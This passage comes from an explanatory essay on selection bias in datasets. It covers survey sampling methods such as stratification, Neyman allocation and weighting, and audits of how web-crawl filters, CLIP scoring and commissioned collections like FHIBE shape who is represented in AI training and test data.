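The model must also be flexible enough to fit the true relation between inputs and outcomes. *Impact of Biases in Big Data* (Glauner, Valtchev and State, 2018) lists logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, among the methods that covariate shift does not affect when there are enough examples. That holds only if the true relation has the shape that logistic regression assumes. Otherwise the model will fit the well-covered inputs at the expense of the others, much as a single straight line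 fitted to two groups follows the larger one more closely.

Selecting records by their label distorts the relation between age and illness. When the clinic records all ill people and a tenth of well ones, it multiplies the odds of illness by ten in both age groups. More records of this kind would only make a model's inflated estimate, that 77% of people over 60 are ill, more precise. The damage is limited because the model would still rank older people above younger ones. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls this distortion prior shift. If the clinic knows that it recorded a tenth of the well people, it can divide the predicted odds by ten to recover the true rates.

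The bias is worse in the last column of the table, where the clinic leaves out well people only if they are young, so selection depends on both the label and an input. Illness appears more common among younger people, which is the reverse of the truth, and dividing all the odds by one number will not correct this error.

In practice it is often hard to tell which kind of selection occurred. Glauner and colleagues describe models that learn to detect electricity theft from past inspections, which concentrated on certain customers for reasons the data do not show. If inspectors chose customers by district and recorded consumption, and the model has both, the relation between those variables and theft may be intact. If they followed tips from neighbours, customers who stole were more likely to be inspected than honest ones with identical records. That amounts to selection by the label, even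 though no inspector knew the label in advance.

### When there is nothing to compare with

The correlation ρ in Meng's formula cannot be estimated from the dataset alone. Everyone in the dataset has R = 1, so the data contain no information about how these people differ from those outside it. Meng and Chooi could calculate ρ because they had election results, and Bradley and colleagues could do so because they had the CDC's counts of vaccine doses. The same surveys also tried to measure how many people were reluctant to get the vaccine, but nobody had a comparable count of those people.

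An earlier benchmark can sometimes substitute for a current one. Chooi corrected the 2024 survey with the average correlation from 2016, and the typical error in Trump's vote share across the states fell from 13 points to 5. The correction required no 2024 results, but it worked because the bias had changed little in eight years. Chooi warns that the bias may change more before future elections.

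Even with a benchmark, the calculated correlation may not measure selection. The formula assumes that the recorded values are true, but people can misremember or lie. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine a population in which half of the people have had a vaccine, and a survey that only those people answer. If a confusing question makes half of them give the wrong answer, the survey's estimate is exactly right at 50% and the calculated correlation is zero, even though no unvaccinated people answered. In the real surveys, false answers may account for some of the error, because Axios–Ipsos worded its question differently from the other two.

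For a predictive model, the benchmark would be inputs and labels from the target population, which the developer usually lacks. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, consider a developer who has full records from one hospital but only a few facts about the country, such as its distribution of income and education and the averages of other variables. These facts can give an upper limit on the model's error for the country, though they are not enough to calculate the error itself. The method weights the hospital's patients to match the country on the factors with a known distribution and assumes the worst case for the rest. In experiments where the researchers knew the true error, the limit was close to it. The guarantee fails if the developer has overlooked a factor that affects both who reaches the hospital and how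 they fare.

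## How is a sample drawn across groups and sources?

Selection bias is hard to measure once a dataset exists, so survey statisticians try to prevent it by controlling who can enter a sample and how likely each member is to be chosen. They define the target population and look for a list of its members. They divide the list into groups, decide how many cases to take from each, and draw those cases at random. Then they follow up with people who refused and weight the cases they have. Few machine-learning teams follow the whole procedure, but every step has a counterpart in building a training or test set.

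### From the intended use to a frame

A model that helps dermatologists choose which referred patients need a biopsy has a different target population from a phone app that anyone can point at a mole. The stated population must also match the people the sampling frame covers. In *Designing Household Survey Samples* (2008), the UN Statistics Division gives the example of a survey of people under 25 that leaves out soldiers and prisoners. The survey team should either include them or describe the population as civilians under 25 who do not live in institutions. By the same rule, a model trained only on images from three city clinics is a model for those clinics' patients.

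Sometimes a good list to sample from already exists. To study the fuel consumption of private cars, Statistics Canada (2023) sampled about 750 vehicles a month from the provinces' vehicle registration files. But lists go out of date. *Sampling for business surveys at Statistics Canada* (2025) stresses that a list of businesses needs continual updating as firms open and close. An archive of medical images also goes out of date when hospitals replace their cameras.

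If nobody has a complete list of the population, a team can list only part of it. In an example from the UN Statistics Division, a survey team draws 10 of a province's 100 villages at random, lists the households in those 10, and interviews every fifth household. Any household in the province has a 10/100 × 1/5 = 1/50 chance of selection, which statisticians call its inclusion probability. In a probability sample, every member of the population has an inclusion probability that is above zero and that the team can calculate.

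Each sampled household had a 1-in-50 chance of being drawn, so it gets a weight of 50, the inverse of its inclusion probability. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) interprets this weight as the number of households in the population that the sampled one stands for. Over repeated draws, a household with this chance adds an average of 1/50 × 50 = 1 to the weighted count, so weighted totals are right on average. This works equally well when some households have a higher chance than others, but it fails for those with no chance, such as households without internet access in a web survey.

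### Random and non-random draws

In a simple random sample, every possible set of cases of the chosen size is equally likely. The drawback is that the number of cases from a small group varies by chance. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a simple random sample of 1,000 will usually contain between 4 and 16 of its members.

Stratified sampling removes this uncertainty. The team divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The overall estimate is also more precise if the members of each stratum are alike in what the team is measuring.

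The frame has to record the attribute that defines the strata, but many image archives, for example, do not record skin type. Statistics Canada's *Sample design* describes one solution, which is to sample in two phases. The first phase collects inexpensive information from a large sample to sort it into strata, and the second takes the expensive measurement on a smaller sample from each stratum. If 5% of an archive's images show darker skin, assistants could note the skin tone in 10,000 random images and find about 500 such cases. Experts would then need to diagnose only those 500 and a random selection of the rest.

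In cluster sampling, the team draws whole clinics, schools or villages at random and takes everyone in them. Multistage sampling adds further draws inside the chosen clusters, as in the village example. Both save money, but they cost precision, because patients of one clinic tend to resemble each other. The usual measure of this loss is the design effect, the factor by which a design increases the squared standard error compared with a simple random sample of the same size. For clusters of m cases each, it is roughly

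design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × δ

where δ is 0 if two patients of the same clinic are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if all patients of a clinic are identical. Suppose δ is 0.05. A sample of 5,000 patients, with 100 from each of 50 clinics, has a design effect of 5.95 and is only as precise as a simple random sample of about 840. With 10 patients from each of 500 clinics, the equivalent is about 3,450. IHSN, the International Household Survey Network, accordingly recommends small clusters.

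Clusters also matter when a developer divides a dataset into training and test data. Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, warn that if patients from one hospital are in both, the model can memorise that hospital's peculiarities and get an inflated test score. They recommend keeping each cluster entirely in either the training data or the test data.

Quota sampling can produce the same group counts as stratified sampling, but without a random draw. Interviewers get a target for each group and choose whom to include. The UN Statistics Division notes that interviewers tend to skip houses with a threatening dog or a locked gate, and that the households they choose are usually smaller than average. Nobody can calculate the inclusion probabilities afterwards. A convenience sample has neither a random draw nor group targets. The team takes whatever is easiest to get,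 such as pupils at cooperative schools or the top results of an image search.

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list four conditions under which a quota sample gives reliable estimates:

- The attributes that define the quotas account for people's chances of taking part.
- Selection within each quota is close to random.
- The size of each group comes from a reliable outside source.
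- People who never respond are similar to those who do, in the quantity of interest.

The last condition is nearly impossible to check, because a survey has no answers from people who never respond. Quotas are still better than nothing because they keep a group from disappearing from the sample, but they don't make the people sampled from a group typical of it.

### How many cases from each group?

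Proportional allocation gives each group its share of the population and so produces a miniature sample. Equal allocation gives every group the same number of cases. Neyman's 1934 paper also contains a rule that minimises the standard error of the overall average:

cases from a group = total cases × (share × spread) / (sum of share × spread over all groups)

The spread is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest within the group. It takes more cases to estimate a group's average precisely when its members differ greatly.

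Suppose that two groups make up 0.9 and 0.1 of the population and have spreads of 1 and 2. Share times spread is 0.9 for the larger group and 0.2 for the smaller, so the smaller group gets 0.2/1.1, or about 18% of the sample. The squared standard error of the overall average is 0.9² × 1² divided by the larger group's number of cases, plus 0.1² × 2² divided by the smaller group's. For a sample of 1,000, the three rules give:

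| Rule | Larger group | Smaller group | Standard error, whole population | Standard error, smaller group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900 | 100 | 0.036 | 0.20 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.041 | 0.09 |
| Neyman | 818 | 182 | 0.035 | 0.15 |

Neyman's rule works because one more case from a group reduces the squared standard error by about (share × spread / cases)². Under the rule this amount is the same for both groups, so moving a case from one to the other cannot reduce the error. The advantage over proportional allocation is small here, since a proportional sample of 1,074 would be equally precise overall. Equal allocation would need about 1,405 cases for the same overall precision, but of the three it gives by far the most precise average for the smaller group.

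*Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) points out that the rule assumes every case costs the same. If costs differ, the standard correction divides each group's share times spread by the square root of its cost per case. If cases from the smaller group cost four times as much, that group's allocation in the example falls from 18% to 10%.

The spreads are also unknown before sampling starts. *TS-Neyman* (2026) addresses this for model testing, where someone must be paid to label each case drawn. The method updates its estimates of the spreads as labels arrive and gives each new case to the group where it should reduce the error most. If the spreads were known exactly, this step-by-step procedure would reach the best possible allocation. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) uses Neyman's rule to decide how many texts from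 each stratum people should code by hand. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) allocates labels to individual examples instead of groups, giving each unlabelled example its own inclusion probability and fixing the total number of labels in advance.

The best allocation depends on the quantity being estimated, and an allocation that is best for one variable may be poor for another. Developers of models that predict rare events often multiply the weight of each error on a positive example by the ratio of negatives to positives. With 99 negatives for every positive, this multiplies the spread among positives by 99, which offsets their smaller share. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) shows that if the two classes had equal spreads before the weighting, Neyman's rule then calls for equal numbers of each. Statistics Canada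 advises survey designers to pick the most important variables and accept a compromise between them.

An estimate for a single group needs about as many cases as an equally precise estimate for the whole country. In an example from the UN Statistics Division, 8,000 households are enough for a national estimate, but getting the same precision separately for urban and rural areas takes 16,000 in total.

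Many surveys combine equal and proportional allocation. *Analyzing Complex Samples Using Statistics Canada Data* describes a survey that could sample 27,500 people. Its designers assigned 125 people to each of eight age-and-sex groups in each of ten provinces, 10,000 in all, and allocated the other 17,500 in proportion to population. Every group had a minimum sample, and larger provinces still had larger samples. This seems a sensible default for training data when a team doesn't yet know on which groups the model will perform poorly.

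Power allocation, which Bankier proposed in 1988, is a smoother compromise. In a simple version, a group's number of cases is proportional to its share of the population raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 gives proportional allocation, and a power of 0 gives equal allocation. If two groups make up 90% and 10% of the population, a power of one half gives the smaller group 25% of the sample. In the earlier 90/10 example, Rolf and colleagues' formula also put a model's average error at its lowest when the smaller group made up 25% of the sample.

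### Refusals and weights

The designers of the Canadian survey drew 43,030 people to get 27,500 respondents, so they expected about 64% to respond. Extra invitations make up for the lost responses but don't correct for differences between people who agree and people who refuse. Replacing someone who refuses with a willing neighbour has the same weakness. Trying the same person again is better. Statistics Canada also suggests releasing a sample in waves, so that the team can see which strata have too few respondents and send more invitations there.

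Suppose a hospital network invites 2,000 patients to contribute images, 1,600 from a group that makes up 80% of the population and 400 from one that makes up 20%. In the larger group 950 agree, a response rate of 59%, and in the smaller group 50 agree, or 12.5%. The R-indicator summarizes such differences. *weightflow* (2026), which describes a software package for survey weighting, defines it as 1 minus twice the standard deviation of people's estimated chances of responding. Here the standard deviation is about 0.19 and the indicator about 0.63. The indicator would be 1 if both groups had responded at the same rate, even a very low one. It can only reflect characteristics that the network recorded for everyone it invited.

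The usual correction is to weight each person by their group's γ/α, which survey statisticians call post-stratification. The 950 people get 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 each, and the 50 get 0.20/0.05 = 4 each. The weighted sample then has the right 80/20 split, but a handful of people have a large influence on it. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the resulting loss of precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

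1. The weights sum to 950 × 0.842 + 50 × 4 = 1,000.
2. The squared weights sum to 950 × 0.709 + 50 × 16 ≈ 1,474.
3. The effective sample size is 1,000²/1,474 ≈ 679.

The 1,000 patients therefore give an average about as precise as 679 equally weighted ones would. If only 25 people from the smaller group and 975 from the larger had agreed, each of the 25 would need a weight of 8, and the effective sample size would fall to about 443. Kish's formula is an approximation that works best when the weights are unrelated to the quantity being estimated.

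The effective sample sizes that Meng calculated for election polls account for bias, whereas Kish's accounts only for chance error. Post-stratification removes bias only if, within each group, the people who agreed resemble those who refused. If the 50 patients who agreed had unusually worrying moles, a weight of 4 would magnify the bias. A larger weight also makes the estimate more sensitive to one odd case. *The Global Representativeness Index* points out that no weight can correct for a group with no cases. For example, weighting cannot make the survey of people in the United States used in *balance* represent Canadians.

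With many attributes, some combinations will have few cases or none. If a team knows the population's shares by age and by sex but not by both together, it can use raking, which adjusts the weights to fit age, then sex, and repeats until both fit. The team can also estimate each person's chance of responding from all the recorded attributes and weight by the inverse of that chance. Oh and colleagues mention capping the most extreme weights, which makes estimates steadier but adds a little bias.

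Analysts should keep the weights with the data because they need them to estimate how well a model performs in the population. The US health survey NHANES, for example, deliberately includes extra older adults and members of minority groups. Oh and colleagues trained a model on the 2021–2023 data to predict diabetes and measured how well it ranked people with diabetes above people without. It scored 0.782 on the people in the survey and 0.809 when they were weighted to resemble the US population. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, but only the second score estimates how well the model performs in that population. Using weights while training the model is a separate choice with its own drawbacks.

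### Pooling hospitals, countries and devices

Combining sources is often the only way to get enough cases, but it can create a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset and has no stable link to it elsewhere. Suppose a team wants 1,000 malignant and 1,000 benign lesions from two archives:

| | Malignant lesions in archive | Benign lesions in archive |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 2,000 | 8,000 |
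| Hospital B | 100 | 9,900 |

The team takes 950 malignant images and 50 benign ones from hospital A, and 950 benign images and 50 malignant ones from hospital B. A model that learned only to tell the two hospitals' cameras apart would be right 95% of the time. It would get the same score if the team split the images randomly into training and test data, but it would be useless in a third hospital. The skin-lesion study SONIC is an extreme case of the same design because all its images are benign.

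The remedy is to sample within each source and keep the ratio of labels the same across sources. The team could take 400 malignant and 400 benign images from A, and 100 of each from B. Knowing the hospital would then not help the model predict the label. The dataset would shrink from 2,000 images to 1,000 because B has only 100 malignant lesions, but the removed images would mostly have trained the model to recognise a camera.

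This draw has very unequal inclusion probabilities. It includes all of B's malignant lesions and about 1% of its benign ones, compared with 20% of A's malignant lesions and 5% of its benign ones. The team should record these rates, since anyone who wants realistic predicted probabilities will need them to correct for the artificial 50/50 mix. Matching also has to cover anything else that differs between the labels. If both hospitals photograph suspicious lesions with a special close-up lens, a model can still use signs of that lens as a shortcut after the hospitals have been matched.

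Adding a column that names the source of every case takes almost no effort, and it lets a developer hold back an entire hospital or country for testing and score the model separately on cases from each device. Oh and colleagues note that standard machine-learning pipelines remove such columns.

Sources can also overlap. Statistics Canada warns that a team drawing from several sampling frames must be able to tell which units belong to more than one. If a patient is in two hospitals' archives and each hospital contributes a random tenth of its patients, that patient's chance of inclusion is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, almost double the 10% chance of a patient in only one archive.

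Choosing hospitals is a stage of sampling. A team that chooses hospitals because they are willing to share data has a convenience sample of hospitals, however carefully it samples patients within each one. According to the design-effect formula, adding hospitals usually improves precision more than adding patients from the same hospitals, but the formula assumes that the hospitals were selected at random.

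### Do images and web text have a usable frame?

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that probability sampling is not feasible for most image data, because nobody can list all the possible images and so the probability of selecting each one is unknown. They cite a conservative estimate that a camera could capture at least 10^400 different images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. Dataset builders instead choose some classes, such as cats and dogs, and collect images for each from search engines or photographers, which amounts to quota sampling. Weighting cannot correct the result, because there is no census of images to weight towards, and images that are not online had no chance of selection. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that where safety depends on keeping a model's failure rate below a required limit, test scores on such data cannot show that the model meets it. The same reasoning extends to text, since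 nobody can list everything that people might type into a chatbot.

One of the paper's calculations overstates the problem. It uses Meng's formula with a correlation of 0.1 between an image's inclusion in the sample and the model's accuracy on it. With that correlation, a developer would have to test on half of all possible images to get within 5 percentage points of the true accuracy. But a small sample from a huge population cannot have a correlation that large. For a billion images out of 10^20, a bound quoted in the same paper limits the correlation to about 0.000003.

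It is more informative to ask how much more likely an easy image is to enter the dataset than a hard one. Suppose a model is right on 80% of images, and the images it gets right are twice as likely to be included. Its measured accuracy will be 1.6/1.8, or 89%, whether the population has a million images or 10^400. The obstacle is therefore that nobody knows this ratio, not that the population is large. They are right that collecting more images in the same way will not reveal it.

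A developer can often avoid the problem by choosing a narrower population. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year can serve as a random sample of that hospital's X-rays, if they change little from year to year. Similarly, the operator of a phone app or chatbot can draw at random from a log of what its users send, which is the population that matters most for the current product. But the log does not exist before launch, and it leaves out people who gave up on the product or never tried it.

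Another option, when the items themselves can't be listed, is to sample something that can. For street photographs, a team can list map squares and hours of the year, draw some at random, and send photographers to those places at those times. Survey teams without a register of households do much the same when they draw villages first. The method is expensive, and the team still has to decide where the photographers point their cameras.

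Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, extend sampling theory from estimating averages to training models, for populations of people, businesses or places. A team draws a probability sample and randomly splits it into a training part and a test part. Zhang, Tam and colleagues call training "representative" if the expected prediction for any given case is the same whether the case is in the test part or outside the sample. They prove that a simple random sample with a simple random split meets this condition for every learning algorithm. The team can then use the errors on the test part to estimate how far off the predictions are for the rest of the population, and subtract the average error. Satellite images suit this approach because a map divides naturally into tiles.

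Zhang and colleagues tried this on 10,000 satellite images, some of which showed coffee fields, drawing 200 at a time. With one set of image features, the uncorrected method underestimated the proportion of coffee fields by 1.8 percentage points on average, and the corrected method by 0.1. However, the correction reduced the accuracy of individual classifications from 94.4% to 92.2%. With a better set of features, accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 98.7%. The theory is an advance for official statistics, where the total matters most. It doesn't answer the missing-frame argument, because they treated the 10,000 images as the whole population and so already had a complete list.

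For code and text, an existing archive can serve as the sampling frame. Lefeuvre and colleagues designed a small programming language in which researchers write down each filter, grouping and random draw that they apply to an archive of code repositories. The software can then compare each intermediate set with the one before it, for example to show how many values of an attribute remain or whether the distribution of project sizes has changed. Of the 65 papers they examined from a conference on mining software repositories, 35 had sampled repositories, and the language could express the sampling strategies of those 35. An earlier review that they cite found that about 37% of papers did not explain how they had selected repositories. Such a record lets readers check how a sample was drawn from the archive, but it does not justify generalizing from the archive to all software.

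A small probability sample can also help correct a large non-random one. *Debiased machine learning for combining probability and non-probability survey data* (2025) considers a reference sample that records people's characteristics and inclusion probabilities, and a non-random sample that records the same characteristics and the outcome. The reference sample shows which kinds of people are underrepresented in the non-random one. It doesn't need outcomes, so for a medical model it would not have to include diagnoses, which are often the most expensive part of the data. The correction works only if the recorded characteristics explain who got into the non-random sample, and nobody yet knows which characteristics would do so for photographs.

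## How representative are datasets taken from the web or commissioned from contributors?

Developers of large models take most of their text and images from the web because no other source supplies billions of examples. The share of each group in such a dataset is an unplanned result of who publishes online, what a crawler downloads and what automatic filters remove. Developers can instead commission a dataset by recruiting people and paying them for photographs or text. A commissioned dataset can record who is in it, but it may be millions of times smaller and has its own selection biases.

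### From the crawl to the training set

About 6 billion people, roughly three-quarters of the world's population, used the internet in 2025, according to *Year in review 2025* from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The 2.2 billion who were offline could not publish anything on the web themselves. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that an active minority produces most web content, and that people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies are over-represented in that minority.

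Many text datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has scanned the web regularly since 2008. Each scan covers 2 to 3 billion addresses, according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026). *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses the archive as a sampling frame because its index lists every page in a scan, so researchers can draw pages with known inclusion probabilities. These probabilities apply only to sampling from the archive, but the chance that a given web page entered the archive is unknown. Some site owners keep crawlers out with robots.txt, a file of instructions that Common Crawl obeys. Only 58% of the archive's page captures yield at least 500 characters of clean text, so pages that are mainly pictures, video or very short posts drop out of a text dataset.

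The web's mix of languages is also very different from the world's. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) surveyed the million most visited websites and found that English was the main language of 50.5% of pages. Japanese came second with 6.2%.

**Language identification.** A program next guesses the language of each page, and developers keep the pages in the languages they want. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of these programs on web text that native speakers had labelled in 109 languages. It used the F1 score, which falls when a program misses text in a language or wrongly assigns other text to it (100 is perfect). GlotLID, the program that supports the most languages, averaged 68.6 on the 96 of these it supports. It averaged 96.5 on FLORES, a standard test of clean, professionally translated sentences. CLD2, an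 older program, did better on the web text, with 79.3, but supports only 68 of the languages.

One reason is that religious text is often the only material available for training such a program in a small language, and a program that has learned a language from the Bible may not recognise it in a forum post. The real losses are probably larger than these scores suggest, because the team had to use existing programs to find pages for the volunteers to label, so a page that no program recognised rarely reached a volunteer. Some volunteers found hardly any text in their language to work on. Better programs help, and *GlotCC* (2024) used one to build a Common Crawl dataset covering more than 1,000 languages.

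The choice of language also affects which places a dataset shows. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) compared French, German, Spanish and Japanese samples from WIT, a collection of images and text from Wikipedia. The countries mentioned in the text varied by language, but rich countries still accounted for a large share.

**Word blocklists.** C4, a cleaned version of one Common Crawl scan, leaves out every page that contains a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that this filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues recounted the documents, and their figures imply that the filter removed about 37% of African American English documents and 8% of all documents. African American English made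 up at most 0.18% of documents in each of the other open language-model training datasets they examined.

Both audits relied on an error-prone classifier trained on tweets to recognize dialects. When native speakers read the C4 texts that the classifier was most confident about, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the texts it picked out were search terms or lists of rappers' names. Of the C4 texts that did contain such features, 51% seemed unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The audits are good evidence that the list removes far more of one kind of text than another, but weaker evidence of how much everyday speech it removes.

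*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) applied the same list and three other filters to sentences from a 2024 scan. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans, while HateBERT, a classifier trained on abusive Reddit posts, flagged 0.4%. The comparison leaves out sentences that every filter passed, so these percentages are not removal rates for all mentions of a group. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That sample deliberately included extra sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the filters' usual error rate may be lower.

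A quality filter compares each page with text from sources that the developer trusts and removes pages that differ too much. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) measured how often seven filters removed sentences or documents that named well-known people. In the table, "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

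| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most is true of the word list and the toxicity classifier, but the two quality filters remove much more text and affect men more. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering. By the rates in the table, their share would fall to 21.2% after the word list and rise to 24.7% after the Reddit-based filter. The web's own imbalance is much larger than either change. The study also counts the people a page mentions, who may have nothing in common with its author.

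The evidence against filters is more consistent for dialect. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text, and 13 of them gave African American English lower scores than White Mainstream English. The 2026 review cites earlier work in which quality filters favoured text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

Losses at successive filtering steps multiply. Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of crawled pages, and a blocklist removes 42% of its pages and 7% of all others. The dialect's share falls to 0.63%. If a quality filter then keeps 30% of the dialect's remaining pages and 60% of the others, the dialect falls to 0.31% of the remaining pages.

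**Deduplication.** Developers also delete repeated text, but few studies have measured how this affects different groups. It could raise the share of small languages by removing copies of English menus and legal notices, but a language whose online text is mostly copies of the same religious book could lose most of its pages.

### Image–text filters and the effect of scale

Developers further filter datasets for models that link images with language by using CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each caption fits its image and keeping the pairs with the best scores. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) compared a model trained on 5 billion English pairs selected with CLIP to one trained on 5 billion English pairs not filtered with CLIP. The model trained on the selected pairs did better on standard,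 mostly Western tests but worse on tests of cultural diversity. Using a second filter, which the team had trained on multilingual web data, also led to worse results on cultural diversity.

Restricting a dataset to English does similar harm. *FineVision* (2025) describes an experiment by Pouget and colleagues in which the restriction raised scores on Western tests but lowered performance for poorer groups. *FineVision* also tested four quality scores of its own as filters and got the best results by keeping all the data, so a filter can reduce coverage without improving the model.

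For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues collected 100 billion image–text pairs from the web without filtering by quality or language, then drew random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion. They gave every model the same amount of training, so each pair in a smaller dataset was used more often. The table shows error rates for their largest model.

| Task | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
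|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in ImageNet, a standard test | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Guessing where a Dollar Street photograph was taken | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Guessing the country of a GeoDE photograph | 50.2% | 47.6% |
| Naming household items in Dollar Street | 48.6% | 47.4% |

Dollar Street shows homes at different income levels around the world, and GeoDE shows everyday objects from several regions. The improvement from 10 to 100 billion pairs was statistically significant across all the tests of cultural diversity, but not across the Western tests.

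More data from the same source gives a model more examples of rare things but does not change the proportions in the dataset. Telugu is the first language of about 1% of humanity, but pages in Telugu supplied 0.036% of the pairs, or about 3.6 million out of 10 billion and 36 million out of 100 billion. When the team showed a model seven small languages more often, so that each made up 1% of its training examples, results improved considerably in those languages and fell slightly in large ones.

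The benefit to poorer households is less clear. The largest gains came in guessing where a photograph was taken, which is different from recognising what is in it. Wang and colleagues report that scale reduced performance gaps between groups, and the gap between regions in GeoDE shrank for all three model sizes. But the gap between income levels in Dollar Street hardly changed, falling from 33.0 to 32.1 points for the largest model and rising from 29.8 to 30.4 for the middle-sized one. When given random images to label "male" or "female", the largest model labelled 85.0% of them "male" after training on 10 billion pairs and 86.6% after 100 billion.

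### Commissioning photographs of people and places

GeoDE has 61,940 photographs and cost $1.08 per image, or about $67,000 in all, not counting researchers' time. It was relatively cheap partly because it shows objects and not people, which also means it cannot be used to test how a model treats different people. Dollar Street documents how its participants gave consent, but AI development was not the stated purpose of the collection.

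*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious project at Sony AI. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas and is meant for evaluating models. Because a model trained on the photographs would get an inflated score on them, the terms of use forbid training, with a narrow exception for tools that reduce bias.

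Three commercial data vendors recruited the contributors online. Contributors had to be adults and show that they could read the English instructions by correctly answering at least two of three multiple-choice questions. They could submit up to ten photographs, including old ones, taken with a 2011 or later camera model with at least 8 megapixels. The vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that wage. Sony AI barred the vendors from paying contributors to recruit others, so that nobody would feel pressured to join.

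Everyone pictured signed a consent form and can withdraw at any time while keeping the payment. If someone withdraws, the team tries to replace their photograph with one of a similar person. The team also painted over bystanders and details such as licence plates, and checked that this did not noticeably change models' results. Contributors reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so the team did not have to guess them from the image, as is usually done.

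| Region | FHIBE | COCO, a widely used web-scraped dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7% | 3.0% |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 11.4% |
| Europe | 4.4% | 34.2% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| North America | 6.0% | 48.3% |

FHIBE is therefore a coverage sample, but it covers some groups sparsely or not at all. Low-income countries supply only 0.3% of it, about the same as COCO's 0.4%, because most of the African and Asian contributors live in lower-middle-income countries. It includes no children and nobody over 75. There are 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and half of them have nine images or fewer.

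Fraud checks further reduced some groups that were already small. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because the person submitting them might not have been the person shown. The removed images more often showed older people, people with lighter skin and people with ancestry from Europe, the Americas or Oceania. Vendors had offered more money for hard-to-recruit groups, such as older people, and the team suspects that this attracted impostors. After the removals, they searched online for photographs of 400 randomly chosen contributors and found 14 of them, which suggests that a few doubtful cases remain among those they did not check.

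### What FHIBE revealed about models

Xiang and colleagues ran existing models on FHIBE for eight tasks, such as finding faces or outlining bodies. The models more often did best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. They more often did worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But the pattern varied by model. For example, the face detector RetinaFace did worst on a group of men with African ancestry, while MTCNN, another face detector, did worst on a group of men with European ancestry and best on a group of women with African ancestry.

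With the detailed labels, researchers can look for causes that a count by skin colour or gender would miss. Face detectors were less accurate for men, and one had particular trouble with bald heads. Three face-verification models were less accurate for women, whose hairstyles varied more from photograph to photograph. Models that divide a face into parts did worse on older people, largely because of grey and white facial hair. A developer could respond by collecting photographs with more varied hair, which is different from collecting more photographs of women or older people.

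FHIBE also helped to explain why models that detect people were more accurate for darker skin in its images but for lighter skin in FACET, another test set. One such model's accuracy depended on the number of visible body parts, and did not differ significantly by skin tone among images with many visible parts. This suggests that pose and obstruction explain the conflicting results, though a real difference is also harder to detect in a smaller set of images.

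Many developers use CLIP to filter training data. In the FHIBE tests, it gave a gender-neutral description to 69% of people with he/him pronouns and 38% of those with she/her pronouns. It was also more likely to associate people of African or Asian ancestry with rural scenes. A filter that uses CLIP to check whether images fit their captions could pass these associations on to the next dataset, although the tests did not examine this.

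### Scraped or commissioned?

| | Wang and colleagues' web dataset | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 billion image–text pairs | 10,318 images |
| Cost of the images | No payment to the people pictured | $10.75 per submitted image, plus about $450,000 in fixed costs |
| Known attributes | Language of the page | Age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone, camera, scene and more |
| Who is likely to be missing | People and places that rarely appear online | Children, people who cannot read English or lack a suitable camera, and people unwilling to publish their photograph |

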